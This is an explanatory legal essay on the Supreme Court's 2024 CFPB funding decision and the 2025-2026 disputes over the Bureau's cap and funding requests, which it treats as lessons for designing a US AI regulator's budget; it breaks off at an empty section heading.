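# CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association and the funding of a US AI regulator

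## How the CFPB is funded and why lenders sued

In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Congress may fund a federal regulator from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead of voting it a budget each year. The regulator was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes and enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards, debt collection and other household finance. The United States has no comparable regulator for artificial intelligence (AI), but anyone who wants to create one must decide how to fund it, and the ruling bears on how much freedom the Constitution gives Congress in that choice. Applying the ruling to AI is an inference, because the case was a dispute about payday loans. The Court decided only whether the funding arrangement was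 constitutional, not whether it would last or whom it would make the agency independent of.

### Congress and the annual vote

The Appropriations Clause, in Article I, section 9 of the Constitution, allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." Officials may spend public money only if a statute permits it. The Supreme Court held in 1851 that this applies no matter how much money the Treasury holds.

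Congress passes such a law, called an annual appropriation, every year for most agencies. The agency requests money for the coming year, the House and Senate appropriations committees review the request, and both chambers vote. An annual appropriation expires, but Congress can also pass a standing appropriation, which keeps money available until Congress changes the law.

The yearly funding vote is one of the main ways Congress steers an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) describes how legislators can use it. They can raise or cut an agency's total funding, move money between activities, or attach conditions that require or forbid particular work, including work on a particular rule. These conditions can appear in the bill or in the accompanying committee report. For instance, a committee that disliked a draft regulation could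 bar the agency from spending any of that year's money on finishing it. The agency would keep its legal power to issue the rule but lose the means to do so. A company that fails to persuade its regulator can therefore take its case to Congress.

Congress can also do all of this by amending the agency's founding statute, but that requires a new law, whereas the budget comes up every year whether or not anyone has a complaint.

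Congress can also restrain an agency by refusing to act. An annual appropriation needs the agreement of both chambers, so either one can block it by doing nothing. A standing appropriation continues until both chambers pass a bill to stop it and the President signs it, or two thirds of each chamber override a veto. A hostile House majority can therefore cut off an annually funded agency's money on its own, but it can do little to an agency with a standing appropriation. Members sometimes try to attach policy conditions on the CFPB to other agencies' spending bills, but the Congressional Research Service finds that this has rarely worked.

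### Why the CFPB got something else

Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis of 2008. The Act made the Bureau responsible for 18 existing consumer protection statutes and added a broad new ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The Bureau could write rules under these laws, bring cases against firms that broke them, and decide some of those cases itself.

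Fisher, in *SCOTUS Reverses Appropriations Clause Invalidation of CFPB Funding*, describes the Bureau's exemption from the normal budget process as an effort to insulate it from politics in Congress. The exemption had precedent, since several other federal financial regulators also get their money outside the appropriations process. According to the Congressional Research Service, the usual justification is that technical experts should be able to carry out their mandate without political direction. The Service adds that financial regulation involves political trade-offs as well as expertise, and that an agency is less accountable to elected officials when it doesn't have to ask them for money.

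Congress also tried to insulate the Bureau from the President, by giving its single director a five-year term and letting the President dismiss the director only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give a single director that protection, and Presidents have since been able to dismiss the director at will.

*Seila Law* did not change how the CFPB was funded. The decision left the agency in the odd position of having a director the President could fire but funding that Congress did not vote on each year.

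### From request to bank account

The mechanism is in the U.S. Code's *Funding; penalties and fines*, the section of federal law that governs the Bureau's money. It works like this:

1. The director decides how much is "reasonably necessary" to carry out the Bureau's work, taking into account what it already has in hand, and requests that sum from the Federal Reserve, normally every quarter.
2. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors must transfer the sum from the "combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System." The Board has no discretion to trim the request if it falls under the cap.
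3. The money goes into a separate account at a Federal Reserve bank, the Bureau Fund, which the director controls.
4. Whatever the Bureau does not spend, it keeps. The money has no expiry date, and the Bureau may ask the Board to invest it in US government securities and credit the interest to the same account.

Nobody in Congress approves the figure, and the statute bars the appropriations committees of both chambers from reviewing the transfers. The director must send the White House budget office copies of the Bureau's financial plans but does not need its consent, and the office cannot ration the money over the year as it does with most agencies' funds. The statute also provides that the money "shall not be construed to be Government funds or appropriated monies." Its drafters presumably meant to free the Bureau from the rules that come with appropriated money, but the provision gave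 the Bureau's opponents one of their better arguments.

Congress kept some oversight. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing arm, examines the Bureau's books every year, and the Senate confirms permanent directors. Members can question the director about the budget at hearings twice a year, but they can't vote it down.

The arrangement also lets the director ask for less, which got little attention in 2010. In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, then acting director, requested no money for a quarter and ran the Bureau on its reserves.

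### The cap

The director's discretion has a ceiling, the funding cap. Congress tied it to the Federal Reserve's total operating expenses in 2009, which the Federal Reserve had reported as $4.98 billion in May 2010, two months before Dodd-Frank became law. So although the statute is written in percentages, legislators knew the dollar amounts they were voting for. The cap was 10% of that figure in fiscal 2011, or $498 million, then 11% in fiscal 2012, or $547.8 million. From fiscal 2013 it was 12%:

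0.12 × $4.98 billion = $597.6 million

After that the dollar amount rose each year with an index of what state and local governments pay their workers, counting benefits as well as wages. The adjustment applies only to increases, so the index can't pull the cap down. By fiscal 2022 the cap was about $734 million, and by fiscal 2024 it was $785 million, some 31% above where it stood in 2013. (In 2025 Congress lowered the 12% to 6.5%.)

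The cap is calculated from a fixed 2009 base, so the Bureau's allowance doesn't grow whenever the Federal Reserve spends more. Short accounts of the case, including Fisher's, tend to suggest that it does by describing the cap as 12% of the Federal Reserve's budget.

The trade associations that sued called the cap illusory, a criticism that had some basis in the early years. In fiscal 2011 the Bureau requested $161 million, about a third of what the law allowed. The criticism was much weaker by fiscal 2023, when the request was within $30 million of the cap. In fiscal 2024 the Bureau drew $729 million, or 93% of the maximum. A regulator that wanted to keep expanding would have reached the cap fairly soon.

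### Whose money it is

The Federal Reserve does not depend on Congress for its budget. It covers its costs with interest on the government securities it holds and charges to the banks it supervises, and it normally sends the surplus to the Treasury. Money that goes to the CFPB would therefore otherwise have gone to the Treasury's general fund. The Congressional Research Service treats funding the CFPB through the Federal Reserve as having the same effect on the federal budget as funding it from the general fund, although the two methods differ in who controls the amount.

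If the Bureau had been funded with private money, its lawyers might have argued that nothing was "drawn from the Treasury" and that the Appropriations Clause did not apply. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both sides accepted that the Clause applied, regardless of how the statute described the money.

This funding arrangement also sets the CFPB apart from most of the other financial regulators outside the budget process, which generally get their money from investment income, fees or assessments (compulsory charges on the firms they regulate). Payday lenders, who pay nothing toward the CFPB's running costs, objected to the rules it wrote.

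### The payday rule and the lawsuit

A payday loan is a small, expensive loan, typically due on the borrower's next payday. Lenders often collect by withdrawing the money from the borrower's bank account. If the account is empty, the withdrawal fails, the borrower may owe a fee, and the lender may try again the same day.

In November 2017 the CFPB issued a rule that barred lenders from attempting another withdrawal after two in a row had failed for lack of funds, unless the borrower gave new authorization. The Bureau had found that repeated attempts added fees and that borrowers who faced them seemed more likely to have their accounts closed. A second part of the rule would have required lenders to check whether borrowers could afford to repay. The Bureau repealed that part in 2020 under a new director, so it never reached the courts that decided the funding question.

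Two trade associations, the Community Financial Services Association of America and the Consumer Service Alliance of Texas, sued in April 2018. They challenged the rule on almost every available ground, including the CFPB's funding. A federal district court in Texas rejected all their claims in 2021. It reasoned briefly that the funding did not violate the Appropriations Clause because a statute authorized the transfers up to a cap.

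The associations appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A three-judge panel rejected nearly all of their arguments. Judge Cory Wilson (2022) wrote for the panel in *Community Financial Services Association of America v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that the Bureau had acted within its statutory powers, had explained itself adequately, and had enough guidance from Congress to make rules. But the panel struck down the rule because of how the Bureau was funded.

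Wilson reasoned that if any statute that hands out money counted as an "appropriation," Congress could never violate the Clause, since Congress enacts all the statutes. The Clause must therefore require more than a law. He based the additional requirement on the Clause's purpose, which he took from the founders' warnings against letting one branch hold both the purse and the sword. On this reading, Congress has a duty to use its control over spending to check the executive, and it can't give up that duty.

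Wilson called the Bureau's funding "self-actualizing, perpetual." He also called it doubly insulated, because neither the Bureau nor the Federal Reserve, which supplied its money, had to ask Congress for funds. Congress had declared in the statute that the Bureau's funds were not appropriated monies, and the panel accepted that description.

*The Founders' Purse* (Chabot 2024), a law review article critical of the decision, reduces the holding to two objections: that the Bureau had broad discretion to set its own budget for an unlimited time, and that it drew on an independent source. Chabot thinks both are complaints that Congress had delegated a legislative power to an agency. The panel itself declined to consider a delegation argument about funding because the associations had not raised one in the district court.

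The Bureau answered that Congress could change the arrangement at any time. Wilson replied that Congress's power to fix a constitutional defect does not excuse the defect. The Bureau also pointed to other regulators that fund themselves, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve. Wilson thought the comparison failed because none of them combined this kind of funding with such wide powers over the economy and a single director answerable to the President.

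That last answer is the weakest part of the opinion, at least as guidance for anyone designing an agency. The panel listed several features (no time limit, amounts chosen by the Bureau itself, the second layer of insulation, and the breadth of the Bureau's powers) and held that the combination was unconstitutional, but it did not say where the limit was. A legislator reading the decision in 2022 could not have told which feature to remove. Another Fifth Circuit judge, Edith Jones, had argued earlier that year that an appropriation to the executive must have a time limit, but Wilson's panel expressly left open whether the lack of one would be unconstitutional by itself.

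Wilson reasoned that the Bureau had legal authority to issue the payday rule but no lawful money to issue it with, so the panel threw the rule out. The Bureau had funded all its other rules from the same source, so this reasoning seemed to put them at risk too. Lower courts later relied on the Fifth Circuit's decision to stay two of them, on credit card late fees and small business lending data.

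Before then, other courts had upheld the Bureau's funding, and the Second Circuit, another appeals court, did so in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed in February 2023 to hear the Bureau's appeal, but only on whether the funding statute violates the Appropriations Clause. Both sides agreed that the Clause applied, so the case depended on whether the statute made an "appropriation". It named a source of public money and what the Bureau could use it for, but let the Bureau choose the amount, up to a cap, for as long as the law stood.

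## What the Court said an appropriation is

On May 16, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, defined an appropriation as "a law that authorizes expenditures from a specified source of public money" for purposes that Congress designates. A statute that names the source and the purpose satisfies the Appropriations Clause. The CFPB's statute met this test because it named the Federal Reserve's earnings as the source and the Bureau's expenses in carrying out its duties as the purpose.

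This source-and-purpose test doesn't depend on how long the money lasts or how much power the agency has, which were two of the Fifth Circuit's main concerns. The purpose requirement is also easy to meet, because an agency's "duties" cover everything it may lawfully do, and Congress could use the same wording for any regulator.

### How Thomas got there

Thomas began with the text. The Clause refers to money drawn from the Treasury, so an appropriation must at least identify a source of public money. He drew the purpose requirement from a neighboring provision, which lets Congress raise armies but limits any "Appropriation of Money to that Use" to two years. He inferred that an appropriation assigns money to some use, and dictionaries published between 1771 and 1828 define the word similarly. At this stage he claimed only that source and purpose were the minimum, and he needed history to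 show that the Clause required nothing else.

Medieval English kings lived mostly on hereditary income, such as rents from Crown lands, and Parliament had little say in how they spent it. When they needed taxes, usually for a war, they had to ask Parliament, which began to specify what the taxes were for. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament took away what remained of the hereditary revenue. It then usually granted money for stated purposes, and often for a limited term, so that the king's ministers had to keep asking for more.

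So far this history helps the lenders at least as much as the Bureau, but Thomas found exceptions. Parliament granted each king money for life to cover the "civil list", which paid for the royal household and much of the civil government, including ministers and judges. It also commonly let the Crown spend "any Sum not exceeding" a stated amount, so the Crown could decide how much to use. American state legislatures could give the executive just as much discretion. Virginia, for instance, made £10,000 a year available to the executive for contingent expenses.

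The First Congress also set spending ceilings. Its first annual appropriations law, in 1789, divided the government's spending into four broad categories, with limits such as $216,000 for the civil list and $137,000 for the war department. Officials didn't have to spend up to a ceiling. In 1803 Congress provided up to $50,000 for gunboats, and President Jefferson reported that he had spent none of it because the situation on the Mississippi had calmed down. Thomas thought the CFPB's power to draw what it needed, up to a cap, was much the same.

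Those grants were not permanent, so he relied on the Customs Service and the Post Office as examples of longer-lasting funding. Customs collectors earned their income from fees and commissions. They charged $2.50 when a ship of 100 tons or more entered port and 20 cents for a permit to land goods. In the largest ports, they also earned half a percent of the money they collected for the Treasury. The Post Office used postage to pay for carrying the mail. Both arrangements continued without an annual vote.

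None of these examples matches the CFPB in every respect. Thomas used the capped grants as precedent for the agency's freedom to choose the amount, and the fee-funded agencies as precedent for the lack of an end date. Much of his disagreement with the dissent was over whether he could combine precedents in this way.

### The lenders' three objections

The trade associations first argued that the Bureau, not Congress, decided how much money it got. Thomas replied that Congress had decided by setting a cap. The director could only choose to take less than the cap, as Jefferson had with the gunboat money.

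The associations also objected that the funding had no time limit. They thought the Clause guaranteed each chamber the power to cut off an agency's money by doing nothing. Thomas answered by pointing to the Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations. Alexander Hamilton had explained in *The Federalist* that this limit would force Congress to vote regularly on whether to keep an army. The Framers therefore understood the value of making an agency come back for money, but they required it only for armies.

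The associations argued that the Post Office was different because it had to persuade people to pay postage, whereas the CFPB could simply demand money. Thomas saw no connection between customers' choices and whether Congress had made an appropriation. That seems right, since a drop in letter-writing would have restrained the Post Office without giving Congress any more control over it.

The associations' last objection was that if Congress could fund the CFPB this way, it could do the same for every civilian agency, and the executive would then hold both the purse and the sword. Thomas didn't deny that Congress could do so. He said the associations had confused the Clause with Congress's power of the purse as a whole. The Clause appears in a list of prohibitions, alongside the ban on taxing exports, and not in the section that grants Congress its powers. It forbids spending without a law,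 and the associations had given no good reason to think it required more. This is a sound answer about the Clause, but it does little to reassure anyone worried that Congress might put the whole civilian government on standing appropriations.

### Kagan on tradition, Jackson on capture

Justice Elena Kagan joined Thomas's opinion in full and wrote a concurrence, which Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined. She argued that the Bureau's funding would have fit with congressional practice at any time in American history. By 1880 there were 138 statutes making standing appropriations. In fiscal 2022, spending that needed no periodic vote made up nearly two-thirds of the federal budget. Congress has also often been loose about amounts and uses. In 1934, for example, it gave the President $950 million for whatever projects he chose.

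Kagan also noted that no federal bank regulator is funded by standard appropriations, and none has been for a long time. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, levies assessments on them. The Federal Reserve Board charges the regional Reserve Banks enough to cover its estimated expenses.

An agency outside finance probably couldn't rely on this concurrence as fully. Kagan's general history covers more than banking, but her modern evidence about regulators comes from finance. Her other modern examples, such as unemployment assistance and scholarships for veterans' dependents, are benefit programs, as are Social Security and Medicare, which account for much of the two-thirds figure. She also explained the CFPB's funding partly by saying that the Bureau had inherited it, along with most of its powers, from the bank regulators, and that explanation wouldn't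 apply to a new AI regulator.

An AI regulator could still rely on Thomas's majority opinion, which seven justices joined and whose rule doesn't depend on which industry an agency regulates. It could also point to the Customs Service and the Post Office, which were not bank regulators. The gap in Kagan's evidence would matter mainly if a later Court began to narrow Thomas's rule.

In a separate opinion that no other justice joined, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Congress had funded the Bureau this way to guard against the risk that powerful regulated firms "might capture the annual appropriations process". Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, in this case because the firms influence the legislators who control its budget. She added that payday lenders were exactly the sort of firm whose influence Congress may have feared. Her legal point was that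 judges shouldn't add limits that the Constitution's text doesn't contain, and she did not endorse the design. The same fear could lead Congress to insulate an AI regulator's budget, but her opinion is evidence of what Congress was trying to do in 2010, not of whether the insulation works.

### Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority should have studied the history of appropriations instead of relying on the dictionary definition. In his view, "Appropriations" was a term of art by 1787, and its meaning came from the long fight between Parliament and the Crown. In 1621 Parliament told James I that it would grant him a moderate subsidy once he had dealt with its grievances. Early in Charles I's reign, the House of Commons offered him customs duties for one year instead of the usual grant for life. In 1628 it withheld money until he accepted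 the Petition of Right, which denied him the power to tax without Parliament's consent.

Parliament could bargain in this way because the king had to come back for more money. If appropriations were meant to give Parliament that leverage, then a law that grants money permanently and lets the recipient choose the amount defeats their purpose. Alito added that even the civil list, Thomas's main English exception, had caused so much trouble that by 1782 Parliament had secured the right to intervene in it.

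He then listed six features of the Bureau's funding. Some, such as the lack of an end date and the Bureau's freedom to choose the amount, had already troubled the Fifth Circuit. Alito also stressed that the money comes from the Federal Reserve Banks, which are not government departments, and that the Bureau can save what it doesn't spend. By September 2022 it had a reserve of nearly $340 million. The government's lawyer could not name another agency, old or new, with the same combination. The Post Office had a narrow job, Congress fixed its postage rates, and it had to pay any surplus into the Treasury every quarter. Modern bank regulators at least charge the firms they supervise or serve. Alito accepted that some of the features might be tolerable separately but thought the combination "deadly."

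He also argued that *Seila Law*, which he had joined, made the problem worse, because a President who can fire the director can tell the director how much money to take and what to spend it on. Thomas did not answer this argument in his opinion, and anyone designing an independent agency should take it seriously.

In answer to the rest of Alito's dissent, Thomas said that Alito never explained what the word "Appropriations" means. Alito came closest when he said that the Clause demands legislative control over the source and use of public money. Thomas replied that Congress exercises this control when it passes a law naming the source and the purpose. Alito also conceded that the Constitution doesn't require annual appropriations, so he needed some way to tell a permissible long-term grant from an impermissible one. Like Judge Wilson, he had no dividing line, but he thought a court could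 say that this law went too far without drawing one.

### Alito's hard cases

Alito warned that under the majority's test Congress could fund an agency with no end date, no cap and entirely private money. The ruling does allow funding with no end date, but whether it allows the other two is more open to argument.

Thomas's opinion for the Court upheld a funding law with no end date. He wrote that Congress can make standing appropriations "at least in some circumstances," but his test contains no time limit, and the only time limit on appropriations he found in the Constitution was for armies. A civilian AI regulator could have permanent funding as far as the Appropriations Clause is concerned.

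A law with no cap on funding would probably pass too, because the test as worded requires only a source and a purpose. Congress set the customs fees but did not cap the Customs Service's total income, and Kagan noted that standing appropriations often name no sum. But the CFPB did have a cap, and Thomas relied on it when he said Congress had determined the Bureau's funding. An uncapped law couldn't be defended on that ground, and a challenger could argue that the Court has never ruled on such a law.

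The challenger could also quote Hamilton, who wrote in 1795 that a law must establish the "purpose, the limit, and the fund" for an expenditure. Chabot cites this passage in the Bureau's favor, and the Bureau's statute contains all three. Thomas's test requires a purpose and a fund but not a limit, so a drafter could avoid the argument by including a cap, even a generous one.

The least settled question is whether the Clause allows an agency to be funded with private money. Thomas's test requires a public source, and he held that money otherwise bound for the Treasury's general fund qualifies, "[w]hatever the scope of the term 'Treasury.'" According to Alito, the Solicitor General, who argued the Bureau's case, admitted that on her reading the Clause would allow an agency to run entirely on private money. The majority neither adopted nor rejected that view.

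If private money funded an AI regulator, it would matter whether the payments were compulsory or voluntary. Compulsory fees under a statute look much like the customs fees that Thomas treated as appropriations, although a law that let the agency set its own levy would raise a separate question about delegating legislative power. Voluntary contributions from AI companies are harder to classify. The opinion doesn't settle whether they would become public money once the agency received them, or would fall outside the Clause because nothing would leave the Treasury.

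Thomas twice described the question before the Court as "narrow." He added that "there may be other constitutional checks" on Congress's authority to create and fund an agency, but didn't name any. *Seila Law* had already enforced one, on the removal of directors. The limit on delegating legislative power may be another, and Alito invoked it in his dissent. He also complained that the majority hadn't explained why it considered only the Appropriations Clause, when the Fifth Circuit had also relied on the separation of powers in general. An agency whose funding statute copied the CFPB's would have a very strong defense to an Appropriations Clause challenge, but the ruling wouldn't protect it from other constitutional claims.

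### Chabot and Zywicki

Chabot thinks the majority was right but could have used much more history. The Constitutional Convention declined to adopt a proposal to restrain perpetual revenue laws. When a member of the First Congress suggested that every appropriation had to expire after two years, James Madison dismissed the idea. Chabot blames the Fifth Circuit's error partly on haste, since the court decided a complicated historical question without asking for additional briefs and overlooked the early customs and postal laws.

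Her most useful new evidence is the Sinking Fund Commission, which the First Congress set up in 1790 to buy back government debt. Congress gave it an initial fund worth more than $400 billion in today's terms, with no end date, and let it direct its own purchases. Within two years the debt it had bought was producing surplus interest, which Congress put into a dedicated fund for the Commission. In 1795 Congress exempted the Commission from the rule that unspent money goes back to the Treasury. This is a good answer to Alito's complaint about the CFPB's reserve, and the interest on government securities resembles the Federal Reserve earnings that fund the agency.

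The Commission bought bonds, though, and did not regulate private companies. Chabot's examples of officials with power over the public are the early US attorneys and marshals, whose fees varied with how much enforcement they did. These examples help to fill the gap that Kagan left outside finance. Even so, no early body had the CFPB's whole combination of powers and funding. Chabot replies that a missing precedent proves little, since George Washington appointed only men to the Supreme Court and nobody concludes from this that the Constitution bars women.

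Zywicki (2025), a law professor who once chaired a task force for the Bureau, argues in *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution* that the Court got the case wrong. He calls Thomas's reading "clause-bound" because it settles the meaning of one word and neglects the purpose of the Constitution's structure. He argues that the branches have separate powers to protect individual liberty, so Congress isn't free to give its powers away.

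Madison expected each branch to defend its own powers. Zywicki doubts that Congress will, because its members care about reelection and their party. A member can gain from a powerful agency by intervening with it for favored constituents, even if Congress as an institution loses. When President Obama made recess appointments while the Senate was still holding short formal sessions, 45 senators, all Republicans, filed a brief against him.

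For the same reason, Zywicki rejects the assurance that Congress can always take the money back. At oral argument, Justice Kavanaugh asked whether Congress could change the arrangement "tomorrow", and the Solicitor General said that it could. But repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the signature of a President who benefits from controlling the Bureau. By his count, only seven Congresses since 1969 have had unified government throughout. He also thinks Jackson's argument about capture is incomplete, because if the financial industry can't influence the Bureau through its budget, the Bureau's own staff, trial lawyers and consumer groups will capture it instead.

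Some of Zywicki's argument doesn't apply to the majority opinion, because Thomas didn't uphold the funding on the ground that Congress could repeal it. Zywicki also writes that the Bureau has never approached its cap, but its recent requests contradict this. Chabot has much stronger evidence of what the Clause meant to the people who wrote it.

Zywicki is more persuasive about the President's control of the Bureau, which her history doesn't address. He and Alito worried that a President might order the director to take as much money as possible. A President who disliked the agency could just as easily order the director to take none, and Mulvaney took none for a quarter in 2018.

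## Why lawful funding has not been secure funding

The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling didn't require Congress to keep the CFPB's funding at its existing level, and it didn't address what would happen if a director declined to collect the money. Both problems arose within eighteen months. In June 2026, the Court widened the President's power to dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies, which matters a good deal for any agency whose head controls its budget.

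### Congress cuts the cap

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a large budget law, P.L. 119-21, also called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. One provision changed the percentage in the Bureau's funding cap from 12% to 6.5% and left the rest of the formula alone. The new percentage applies from fiscal 2013 onward and keeps all the wage adjustments since then, so the cap fell in proportion:

$823 million × 6.5 ÷ 12 ≈ $446 million

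The law cut the CFPB's funding cap for fiscal 2025 by 46%, to about $446 million. That was less than the $498 million Congress had allowed in fiscal 2011, when the Bureau was still hiring its first staff. Rohit Chopra, the director under President Biden, had projected a budget of $810.6 million for fiscal 2025 and had already drawn $494 million before the law passed, $48 million more than the new maximum for the whole year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the cap for fiscal 2026 is about $467 million.

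Congress used budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending laws that limits Senate debate, so a bill needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The 2025 law passed the Senate 51 to 50, with the Vice President breaking the tie. Each provision in a reconciliation bill must be mainly about the budget. Senate Republicans first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that this didn't qualify, so they settled for 6.5%.

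Zywicki's doubts about repeal were based partly on the 60-vote threshold, but the 2025 law shows that a large cut can pass with far fewer votes when one party holds the House, the Senate and the presidency.

A standing appropriation therefore changes who has to act, but it binds no later Congress. It may even be easier to cut in one respect. Reconciliation mostly deals with spending that continues without a yearly vote, while annual appropriations bills normally need 60 votes in the Senate. A narrow majority could use it to shrink a regulator with standing funding but would usually need some of the other party's votes to pass a smaller annual budget. (That majority could, of course, refuse to pass the annual budget at all.)

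Members of Congress have also introduced bills to put the Bureau on annual appropriations, set its funding cap at $0, or abolish it. Another bill would restore the 12% cap.

### The director who stopped asking

Even after the cut, the Bureau could lawfully request more than $400 million a year. But only its director could make the request.

Trump fired Chopra in February 2025 and made Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, acting director. The day after his appointment, Vought requested $0 for the next quarter, writing that the Bureau's reserves were "more than sufficient" and in fact excessive. The reserves fell from $350 million in April to $115 million by the end of September. They let a hostile director run the agency for months without requesting anything, although Congress's decision to let the Bureau keep its unspent money should have made it more independent.

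Vought was also trying to dismiss most of the staff. The employees' union sued, and in March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal district court in Washington issued a preliminary injunction temporarily barring the dismantling of the Bureau. In October Vought told an interviewer that he was working to "close down the agency" and expected to succeed within a few months.

By November the reserves were running out, so he could no longer say that the Bureau had plenty of money. Instead he said that the law forbade him to ask for more, citing an opinion he had requested from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind executive agencies.

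The dispute was over the statute's phrase "combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System." "Earnings" can mean all the money received, as it does for a worker, or profits, as it usually does for a company. In *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), the government's lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel chose the second meaning, defining the Federal Reserve's earnings as its revenues minus its interest expenses.

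The Federal Reserve had no earnings under that definition. It had made a profit every year from its opening in 1914 until 2022. It then raised interest rates to fight inflation and had to pay banks more on their deposits than it earned on its securities. In 2009 it took in $57.9 billion more in interest than it paid out, but in 2024 it paid out about $68 billion more than it took in.

The Office cited dictionaries that define earnings as what remains after costs. It also noted that Congress used "revenues" elsewhere in Dodd-Frank and did not adopt a House version of the bill that named no source for the money. Congress had also provided a fallback, since a director who finds the Bureau's funds insufficient must report this to Congress and the President and can ask for an appropriation. Vought sent that report in November. If his reading had prevailed, the Bureau would have had to ask Congress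 for money whenever the Federal Reserve was running at a loss, although Congress had never voted to change how the Bureau was funded.

The theory came from outside the government. Hal Scott, an emeritus professor at Harvard Law School, published it in the *Wall Street Journal* five days after the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling, and companies the Bureau was suing, including the payday lender Ace Cash Express, took it up. In 2024 the Bureau fought the theory in court and called the companies' definition of earnings "cramped." It dropped the Ace case in April 2025 and by November had adopted its opponents' position. Standing funding is supposed to stop regulated firms from using Congress to pressure the regulator, but here a new director applied the firms' argument to the Bureau's budget.

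### What the courts decided

The union asked Jackson whether her injunction allowed Vought to close the Bureau by letting its money run out. On December 30, 2025, she ruled that it didn't. She held that "combined earnings" means all the revenue the Federal Reserve takes in, and that reading it as profits went against the statute's text and purpose and the way both agencies had always understood it. She also observed, Banking Dive reported, that the transfers had gone smoothly even in the years of losses. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules* quotes her finding that the only new circumstance was "the administration's determination to eliminate an agency created by Congress."

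She ordered the Bureau to request enough money to carry out its legal duties. On January 9, 2026, Vought requested $145 million but told the Federal Reserve that he still disagreed with the court, according to Sheppard Mullin's *In a Retreat, CFPB Submits $145 Million Funding Request Following Court Order*.

Judge Edward Davila reached the same conclusion in March 2026, in a case brought by three nonprofit groups that use the Bureau's data on mortgages and consumer complaints. His reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows where the statute was weak.

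The statute requires the Federal Reserve to transfer the amount that the Bureau's director determines, but it doesn't expressly require the director to request the money. The government argued that Vought had never refused to give the Federal Reserve a figure, because the Federal Reserve had never requested one. Davila agreed that the text doesn't specify who must contact whom, but he reasoned that a director who must carry out the Bureau's functions must also ensure that it has the money to do so. Every earlier director had acted on that understanding.

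Davila then held that the director had no authority to decide whether the Federal Reserve had earnings. This is the hardest point for the government to answer, because the Federal Reserve wanted to pay. Its chair, Jerome Powell, told the Senate in February 2025 that the law was "very clear" on the Federal Reserve's duty to continue the transfers.

Davila found that dictionaries supported both sides' readings of "earnings" and that Dodd-Frank's other uses of the word gave little help. But the Office of Legal Counsel had deducted only interest expenses, which didn't match any ordinary idea of profit, and the Federal Reserve had never reported a figure calculated that way. The Reserve Banks also send their surplus to the Treasury every week, while the Bureau draws money every quarter. The Office hadn't explained how to treat a quarter with both profitable and loss-making weeks.

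He gave most weight to Congress's aim of providing steady funding. He predicted that the profits reading would cut off the Bureau's funding in times of economic upheaval, when consumers most needed the Bureau. That is doubtful as a general rule, since the Federal Reserve earned a great deal in 2009, just after the financial crisis. Its recent losses came from raising interest rates, but a consumer regulator shouldn't lose its budget because of monetary policy either.

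By January 2026 the Federal Reserve was making small profits again, and the government argued that the case no longer mattered. Davila disagreed, because Vought's lawyers still said he would stop requesting money for the CFPB whenever the profits disappeared.

Some lawyers think the judges were wrong. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argues that reading "earnings" as revenue creates a serious problem under the Appropriations Clause. The 2024 opinion gives this argument some support, because Thomas described the Bureau's money as surplus that would otherwise have gone to the Treasury, and a Federal Reserve that is losing money has no surplus to send. But the Federal Reserve carries its losses forward and makes them up before it resumes payments to the Treasury, so a dollar spent on the Bureau during those years still costs the Treasury a dollar later. The Federal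 Reserve was also losing money when the Court upheld the funding, although the Court didn't consider what "earnings" meant.

A third judge, Ann Aiken of the federal district court in Oregon, ruled on September 25, 2026, in a suit brought by states and the District of Columbia. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*, she agreed with the other two that the director must request funds and that "combined earnings" means gross revenue, without subtracting expenses. The states had also sued the Federal Reserve Board, and she declared that it must transfer the amount the director determines is needed.

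Aiken went further than Davila by finding a constitutional violation. She wrote that Vought had tried to close the Bureau through "the frustration of a lawful appropriations system devised by Congress." The 2024 ruling seems to have helped the Bureau here in a way few people discussed at the time. Because the Court had held that the funding statute was an appropriation, an official who blocked the money was interfering with Congress's power over spending.

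The litigation continues. The full federal appeals court in Washington upheld Jackson's injunction and sent the case back to her to decide whether to modify it to allow layoffs, according to American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*. The Bureau appealed Davila's decision to the Ninth Circuit in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor found this surprising, in *CFPB surprisingly appeals Judge Davila's funding decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026), because the Bureau had seemed to be giving up the argument. The Oregon docket showed no appeal by mid-November. By then Vought had left the Bureau, and Mark Paoletta was its acting director.

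These rulings stopped the Bureau from running out of money, but none specified how much it should receive. Davila ordered the director to request whatever amount the director determines to be "reasonably necessary." On March 30, 2026, Vought requested $75.8 million for the next quarter. Four such requests would total about $303 million a year, roughly 65% of the reduced cap and 42% of what the Bureau drew in fiscal 2024. The Bureau's staff shrank from 1,758 in fiscal 2024 to 1,174 by late March 2026. Jackson's injunction sets a rough minimum because the money must cover the Bureau's legal duties, but a director who wants a small agency can still give a low estimate of what those duties cost.

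### The President and the director

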